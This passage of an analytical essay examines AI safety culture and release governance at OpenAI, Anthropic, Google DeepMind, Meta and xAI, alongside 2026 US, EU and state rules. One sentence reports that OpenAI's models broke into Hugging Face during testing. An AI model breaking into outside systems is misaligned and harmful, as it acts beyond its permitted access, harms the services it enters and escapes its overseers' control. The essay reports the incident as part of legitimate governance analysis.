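California and Illinois also try to help staff who disagree with a company's decision. In California, a developer may not stop "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, from reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to directors every quarter. The Illinois bill contains much the same duties.

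These protections cover only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. This part of the law does not protect a safety researcher who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It also does not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with critical incidents, though California's general whistleblower statute may help. Employees must also recognise a danger before they can report it, and the people best placed to do so may not if their colleagues have come to accept the risk as normal.

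### Europe's attempt to require a healthy culture

European law comes closer to regulating culture directly. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers one voluntary way to meet those duties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

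Companies that sign the chapter commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework that keeps the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. As in California, each company writes its own framework, but Measure 8.3 of the code also commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the code's examples of such a culture: leaders set the tone, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, staff are independent enough to assess risks without bias, and the company responds to concerns raised through internal channels.

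Most of these examples are what Schein called artifacts, the visible parts of a culture. An official can confirm that a reporting channel exists, but it is harder to confirm that people trust it. Still, incentives can affect what staff do, whatever they believe about safety. If a company stops paying bonuses for launching on time, its staff have one less reason to ignore a doubtful test result.

### Voluntary federal rules and a forced withdrawal

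The formal arrangements are looser in Washington. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax and rejected calls for new regulation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, nevertheless tests some companies' models. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, so participation was formally up to each company.

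The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from late September 2026, also relies on companies' willingness to comply. Trump called its four commitments "morally binding". One was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article that strongly criticises the accord. A moral commitment carries no fine, so a company's leaders decide how much an evaluator sees and what happens when the findings are unwelcome. The article argues that companies under such a regime share what they want and hide the rest, and it points to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two days after the company's president signed the accord.

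Events in June 2026 had already shown that the government could override a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Losing them for 19 days probably worried Anthropic more than a $1 million fine would have. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, argues that they amounted to a licensing system in practice, although there was no formal licence.

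Staff therefore make the final decision only when officials let them. But the override left that decision to officials' judgement rather than to a rule, and companies cannot easily predict the criteria officials will use. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials also depend on the companies for much of what they know. They can test a model that a company hands over, but they will struggle to learn of a worrying result that an engineer never wrote down. Unless the government tests every model thoroughly itself, a company's culture affects which problems reach the officials who might intervene.

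### Does law create culture?

Law may also shape culture. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes government under management-based rules as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and oversees how well they do it. An AI company that must publish a framework needs people to write it, and those people acquire a budget, a place in meetings and a reason to defend the document. Coglianese and Lazer write that a duty to plan can force managers to study risks they would otherwise have thought too costly to investigate. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that the code would push developers towards safer practices.

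So far the companies seem to have influenced the laws at least as much as the laws have influenced them. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's original bill, said that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law" (TechRepublic, *RAISE Act*). Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). It is too early to rule out a later effect on the companies, since California's law is less than a year old and the other two are not yet in force. If law does create culture, the companies with the weakest safety practices before 2026 should change the most, and the differences between companies should shrink. Hiring compliance officers would be weak evidence of cultural change if those officers never delayed a launch.

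### Do detailed rules help?

Stricter law may not remedy a weak culture. Critics of detailed rules fear that staff will tick boxes and stop thinking, and INSAG had the same worry about procedures at nuclear plants. The old meat inspection law, for example, required inspectors to be present continuously and to check carcasses by sight and smell, though those checks were badly suited to finding bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms required to buy a particular pollution control may rely on it and neglect changes that would do more good.

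This objection requires a change to the argument about judgement. Culture matters more when a rule controls less of the outcome, which has little to do with how detailed the rule is. A law requiring 14 days of testing would make every company test for that long, but culture would still affect whether a company spent the time searching for dangerous capabilities or rerunning easy questions. Light rules can also encourage box-ticking, since a company could cover California's ten subjects in ten bland paragraphs. An auditor might then find that the company had complied with a framework that required almost nothing of it.

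### Can culture survive competition without law?

The common-incentives explanation suggests a more serious objection, that without law, competition leaves culture little influence. In the earlier example, pressure from a rival that did no testing cut the difference between two companies' testing times from 10 days to 2. Suppose a law now makes all three companies test for at least 7 days, while customers will still wait only 4 days longer than the fastest company takes. The cautious company can test for 11 days and the hasty one tests for 7, so they differ by 4 days instead of 2. A legal minimum can give culture more influence if it also binds the fastest rival, so under intense competition the claim that culture matters most where the law sets no rules can be false.

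Some of what the companies did in September 2026 fits this account. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation and for independent tests before release, and OpenAI representatives said the company had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. Companies would have good reason to want common rules if competition kept each of them from slowing down alone. But the Associated Press reported that analysts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted public favour and control over their own safety terms. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had also paused work on its Astra model a few weeks earlier, though no law required it to, so competition had not removed all its freedom to delay.

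Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that sets common safety standards without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the three had been in talks for several weeks and needed no waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that American antitrust regulators were already signalling scepticism about an exemption.

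If the body set a demanding minimum and all three kept to it, each could test for longer without losing customers to the other two. A company that did not join could still launch sooner. The members would also write the standard themselves, so the habits and interests that influence their own frameworks would probably influence it too.

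## Who decides whether a model is released or stopped?

The law leaves most release decisions to the companies, so the outcome depends on who inside each company has the power to make them. Companies differ in who recommends a release, who decides, who can veto it, and who would know if the company skipped the process. That knowledge matters because a director with the authority to stop a launch can't use it if nobody mentions a worrying test result.

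### OpenAI, from test results to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical level of a dangerous capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, staff then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

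If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI will do to prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. For a model at the Critical level, such as OpenAI's Astra, the group must make this judgement during development.

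The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone he designates. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and may reject its advice. It may also decide without the group, because the group cannot "filibuster" under the framework. Altman would not necessarily break any rule by approving a model before the group had met. Employees can report a suspected breach and, if they have a reason to ask, can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

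The advice also depends on who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the teams that build the models took over these assessments, the Safety Advisory Group could receive a more favourable account even if its formal role stayed the same.

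OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for this procedure. It also says OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and makes the directors of an Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under the European rules.

### The committee that can halt a release

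The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, is above the chief executive. Its original members included Altman, so he helped review his own release decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman had left it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

The committee's present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The non-profit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had reviewed the plan and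 obtained commitments in return for not opposing it.

In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the non-profit and would have "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. It could stop the model in the earlier example, which solved 19 hacking tasks when the limit was 20. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

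The chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked to delay two models and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know which models were involved or why. The lack of resistance may mean that the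 committee's veto is well respected, or that the committee has used it only when a delay mattered little to the company.

The same report found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors, so they probably depend on the company for most of their information. A second approval adds little protection when it is based on the same information as the first. Suppose the chief executive would wrongly approve 30 per cent of dangerous models, and the committee, working from its own evidence, would wrongly approve half. If their mistakes were independent, 15 per cent of dangerous models would get past both. But if the committee saw only the reports that had misled the chief executive, it would tend to approve the same models, and the share could approach 30 per cent.

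A veto over release also comes late in a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and public deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before there was a release to veto. The California memorandum covers "model development and deployment", so the committee's authority extends to testing, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

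Nearly all the non-profit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, on such directors: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two states required OpenAI to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only the non-profit. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the corporation's board meetings but cannot vote. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", or whether the right would still apply after a sale of shares to the public.

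The attorneys general provide an outside check on OpenAI that ordinary companies don't have. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, and senior managers must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. But those lawyers would learn of a skipped safety review only if someone told them or they knew to ask.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

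At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the officer together decided whether to proceed with the model. Before proceeding, they had to send the decision and the supporting reports to the board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board by another route. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, changing several of its commitments.

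Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish as the officer in October 2024. Both co-founded Anthropic, as did its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Founders have authority with staff and may be harder to overrule than a hired compliance manager. But they built the company together and own large stakes in it, so agreement between the officer and the chief executive is weaker evidence that a release is safe than it would be if their interests differed.

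The trust is meant to supply an outside view. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, names the four trustees in office in October 2026:

- Neil Shah, the chair, a global health specialist who was formerly managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities
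- Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis
- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard

The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, so the founders' early choices could continue to shape the trust after those trustees leave. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

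The trust's power is slower than that of OpenAI's committee, which can halt a particular release. The trust acts mainly by choosing directors, who can then instruct or replace the chief executive. This could be a powerful way to change the company's direction over several months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch that is days away, because trustees who object must persuade the directors to act.

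### What the share listing left unsaid

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders belong to Founder LLC, a company that holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the voting power, so the public can never outvote the founders (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

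The founders use this voting majority to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how the share votes, so four of them can direct it. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. With all seven board seats filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three. But one seat was empty in October, and if it was one of the trust's, the board could have split three to three.

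The board's nominating committee can also limit the trust's control over one of the trust's four board seats. It can reject the trust's choice of director for that seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and it can put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's staff. Employees at other companies can also influence who runs the company, but usually only by threatening to leave.

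Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors may give up profit for safety with less risk of shareholders successfully suing them, but the law does not require them to. Anthropic expects to ask its new investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars in its first years on the market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The founders' votes protect them if investors lose patience, but the company could still need more money.

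Anthropic's prospectus describes votes in detail but does not make clear who makes the final decision on whether to release a powerful and potentially dangerous model. Frazier said he had not seen any "explicit mandate" that such a decision go to the board. The scaling policy sets out some of the missing procedure, but the company can revise it. Under the 2025 version, the board had to approve changes and consult the trust, but did not need the trust's consent.

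### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews models against the company's ethical and safety standards, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework also names the Trust and Compliance Council, a wider Google body.

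When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The framework allows general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds this case adequate. In effect, a council can veto a release, but the framework does not specify which council will review a given model. Council members are also part of the company whose products they review. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and the management and directors of Google's parent, Alphabet, have final authority. Outsiders can learn whether a council met only from what Google publishes or an employee discloses.

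Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams review a model's remaining risk, with specialists from other fields where needed. A leadership team then asks for more information, requires further safeguards or approves the release. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors cannot easily stop a release he strongly wants.

xAI published the thinnest procedure of the five. Its August 2025 framework proposed a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, but set up no committee that could overrule Musk. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026. For signs that something has gone wrong, the framework relies partly on whistleblowers.

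| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto | Who would know if the company skipped the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he names | Safety and Security Committee | The advisory group, and employees who ask for its findings |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, whose majority the trust appoints | The officer, and the board and trust if they expect a report |
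| Google DeepMind | Teams that write the safety case | A council, for the safety case | The council, or Google's management | Council members and the teams involved |
| Meta | Product teams and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Zuckerberg | The reviewers |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not named in the framework | Musk | Employees close to the release |

OpenAI and Anthropic have built the most elaborate checks, and both began with founders who said that profit should not control advanced AI. Present competition alone doesn't easily explain the differences between the five companies, since they all compete for the same customers and researchers. But the table compares written powers, and OpenAI had already found that a written power can have little effect in practice.

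### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. The directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no further explanation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest.

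Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

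The staff had a financial reason to sign the letter, as well as loyalty to Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. We therefore can't tell from the letter how many people signed because they trusted Altman, how many because they wanted to sell their shares, and how many because they did not want to be the only one on their team who stayed behind.

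The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and finished in March 2024. It found that the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

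These events can be read as a failure of governance. The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but within a week of using it they lost their own seats. Most of the company's value lay in staff who could leave, and it could not keep its models running for long without Microsoft's money and computers. If the board could not uphold a dismissal over honesty, it might have found it even harder to stop a profitable product because of a danger that staff considered remote.

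The other reading is that staff corrected a bad decision. The directors had asked several hundred people to accept the loss of a popular leader and had given only a single phrase as the reason. They had not prepared Microsoft or found a successor whom staff would follow. On this view, the episode is little evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a model because of a clearly documented danger, especially since the review found that safety was not the reason for the dismissal.

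Helen Toner, one of the dismissed directors, complicated that finding in a May 2024 podcast. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that board members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she was right, the board's loss of trust in Altman was hard to separate from concern about safety, because directors can't oversee safety through a chief executive whose reports they don't believe. OpenAI's new leadership rejected her account and pointed to the review.

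A better explanation might have kept some staff from signing, and if half had stayed, the directors would still have had a company to run. But the directors would have needed staff support however good their reasons were, and the pending sale gave staff a reason to withhold it. The second reading explains why this board lost so badly, but a more skilful board would still have had the weakness identified in the first. Any laboratory whose employees own valuable shares and can easily find other jobs would have the same weakness, so it is not specific to OpenAI's culture.

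OpenAI's present arrangement makes the veto easier to use. Delaying a model for three weeks threatens much less of an employee's wealth than removing the chief executive, which may be why Kolter met no resistance. Management can also stop a model itself, as it did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in safety tests. The veto would be harder to use if the committee wanted to stop a model for a year while Altman, the staff and the investors all wanted to release it. The memorandum would give the committee the right to refuse, but the board also had the right to dismiss Altman.

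### Is Anthropic's arrangement untested?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2026 that Anthropic's governance is untested. The criticism is fair when applied to the trust, which has appointed directors but has never had to remove a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its directors would stop a release that the founders wanted, or what would happen if they did.

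This criticism is weaker when it comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's previous structure collapsed in four days when it was tested, and its replacement is only a year old. Two unopposed requests for delay are not a hard test of the new structure. A defender of Anthropic could add that good governance should prevent such a confrontation, because trustees who choose sensible directors, and directors who hear about problems early, may never need to overrule anyone.

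But the public record would also be quiet if the trustees had never tried to restrain the company. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know about cases where the directors or trustees disagreed with management, and what happened next. Anthropic could publish how many releases its board has questioned, delayed or changed, without revealing anything about the models. OpenAI disclosed its two delays only because Kolter had to testify in court.

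Anthropic's listing has also made its arrangement somewhat more like OpenAI's in 2023. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can ignore an angry shareholder, but not several thousand employees whose shares now have a public price. If the trust and the nominating committee ever disagree about that one contested director, those employees will decide the outcome.

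## How did founders and first employees shape each company?

OpenAI's founders worried that Google would control advanced AI, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI partly because he distrusted both Google and OpenAI. Each group decided to build the technology itself. The founders then hired people who agreed with them and chose investors and legal forms that limited what they could do later. Some of these choices still constrain the companies, while others lasted only a year or two.

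### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had already written about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In January 2014 the founders sold the company to Google, reportedly for about £400 million, and Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever constrained anyone.

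The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended talks with DeepMind's founders, who had spent years seeking more independence. According to the report, they wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Two years later, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge.

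The founders' concern lasted for years, but after the sale they needed Google's consent to act on it, and Google had less reason to agree as DeepMind became more valuable. An early choice about ownership can therefore restrict later choices, even if nobody's beliefs change. Beliefs may have changed too. The founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, but in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

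### OpenAI's non-profit start

Sam Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to which donors had pledged $1 billion. They said that researchers who did not need to earn a financial return could concentrate on benefiting humanity. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts critical of Anthropic, Samin argues that OpenAI hired much of its talent because it was a non-profit, and that Anthropic's public statements about safety now attract people in the same way. His claim is hard to check, because someone who joins for the mission may also like the work and the pay.

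In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that if a careful project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also said it had to stay at the "cutting edge" of AI capabilities, because it did not think that arguing for safety from outside would be enough.

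To stay at the frontier, OpenAI needed far more money than its donors had given, which by its own account was about $130 million. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Employees could now hold a financial stake too, which gave them a reason to oppose the board after it dismissed Altman in 2023.

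### The group that left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Fortune that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman. Amodei also objected to how commercial OpenAI was becoming through its partnership with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026).

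Amodei's team had already been working differently from the rest of OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information. While OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research publicly, Amodei pressed for reviews of whether publication could be dangerous, and he made much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this concern delayed Microsoft's investment by several months. Some of Anthropic's early culture therefore came with its founders, who had formed it in opposition to OpenAI's.

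The split also changed the makeup of OpenAI's staff, and by Schneider's reasoning the company's next hurried decision would have met less resistance. Management tried to replace the people who had left, hiring Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But a new specialist rarely has the standing of a research chief who has been there for years. Those who left also included several people who had built GPT-3, so the departures did not neatly separate cautious staff from ambitious ones.

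Anthropic's existence then made it easier to leave OpenAI. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can decline faster when its most demanding members have somewhere better to go, because they are also the most likely to complain. An OpenAI researcher worried about safety in 2019 had few comparable employers to choose from, but Leike was able to move to Anthropic in 2024. Such moves may have made Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI less so, even if nobody at either company changed their mind.

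### Anthropic's first hires

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The movement came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

Anthropic also screened applicants for their outlook. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than a dozen people. Recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for policy and back-office jobs. An archived copy of Anthropic's careers page supports these recollections. A hiring manager described the interview to one unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". In a 2022 memo found in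 court records, Amodei told staff that he saw a 20 to 30 per cent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it.

Ivan Vendrov, a junior employee at Anthropic at about that time, recalls the months from October 2022 to May 2023 in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). A recruiter asked him whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, though it was unclear to him whether the job depended on his answer. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained that this set the wrong tone and said he would have preferred rice and beans.

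One lunchtime conversation shows how a shared belief can become hard to question. Someone said that everyone was there because they worried about "x-risk" (existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad). A colleague replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, and they changed the subject. Nobody rebuked the colleague, but a newcomer at the table would have learned which answer people expected.

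Vendrov warns that he wrote little down at the time, gives only the gist of conversations, and remembers emotional moments best. He was also unhappy at Anthropic. The decisions he had hoped to influence had mostly been made, and the company was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to earn money for larger models. His account suggests that commercial pressure already affected Anthropic when, by his estimate, it had about forty employees, though a single memoir cannot show how his colleagues saw it.

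The pledge may have weakened financial incentives less than it seems. An employee with shares worth $3 million who has promised two-thirds to charity will keep $1 million, so she personally loses less if the share price falls. But if she thinks the donation would save lives, she has a moral reason to want the other $2 million to keep its value. The pledge then replaces part of her selfish reason to want the company to succeed with an altruistic one, which may be harder to recognise as a conflict of interest.

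### From forty employees to five thousand

Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Nolan. Growing from forty to 5,000 in 49 months at a steady rate means doubling about every seven months, so even if nobody ever left, half the staff would have been there for less than seven months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky put the actual median tenure at about nine months. If his estimate is right, half the staff joined after about mid-February 2026, the month in which Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, so few of them would have worked under the old version.

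Money also changes who applies. In August 2026 Axios reported, citing one source, that Amodei feared new employees were joining for the pay and not for the mission (Landymore recounts the report). Suppose 30 per cent of applicants care mainly about safety, and the culture interview passes 90 per cent of them and 40 per cent of the rest. About half of those who pass will care mainly about safety. If high pay attracts enough other applicants to reduce the 30 per cent to 10, only 20 per cent of those who pass will care mainly about safety. To keep the share at half, interviewers would have to cut the pass rate for the other applicants from 40 per cent to 10.

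Amodei has tried to use Anthropic's reputation among recruits to influence its rivals. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks recruits who have turned down other companies to tell those companies why. If enough of them mention safety, rivals have a commercial reason to improve it. But the plan depends on recruits choosing Anthropic for its safety, and some may be drawn by money, since the listing had just made hundreds of Anthropic employees millionaires.

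The company's original source of recruits may be shrinking too. Some prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are a small sample, and former employees may be more critical than those who stay. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

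Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Junior technical posts had become a smaller share of hiring, and managers were placing more weight on autonomy and judgement. Such a company may need to teach its habits to fewer people, but each of them supervises more work. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and a questioning attitude helps only with the work that somebody checks.

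### What Meta and xAI made normal

In 2013 Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, to set up Meta's AI laboratory, and LeCun insisted that its researchers publish their work openly. He was also a prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival. Researchers there probably had to justify withholding a result more than publishing one, while Amodei was pressing for the opposite rule at OpenAI.

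Openness also suited Meta commercially. The company made its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away, and doing so could weaken rivals that charged for theirs. In July 2025, as Meta spent heavily on a new laboratory for what it called superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. LeCun announced his departure that November. Meta's tradition of openness had lasted more than a decade, but for most of that time it also served the company's interests, so its survival is weak evidence that habit sustained it.

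Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven other founders, several of them from DeepMind and OpenAI. He argued that an extremely curious AI would be the safest kind, because it would find humanity interesting enough to preserve. On that theory, making a model seek the truth is itself safety work, and there is less need for a separate team that can delay a launch. xAI introduced its first chatbot, Grok, less than four months after the announcement.

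Musk also registered xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to the one Anthropic uses. The company had given up this status by May 2024, but the change went largely unnoticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025. By February 2026 at least half of xAI's twelve founders had left, so whatever remains of its founding culture depends heavily on Musk.

### Why a careful company might want to lead

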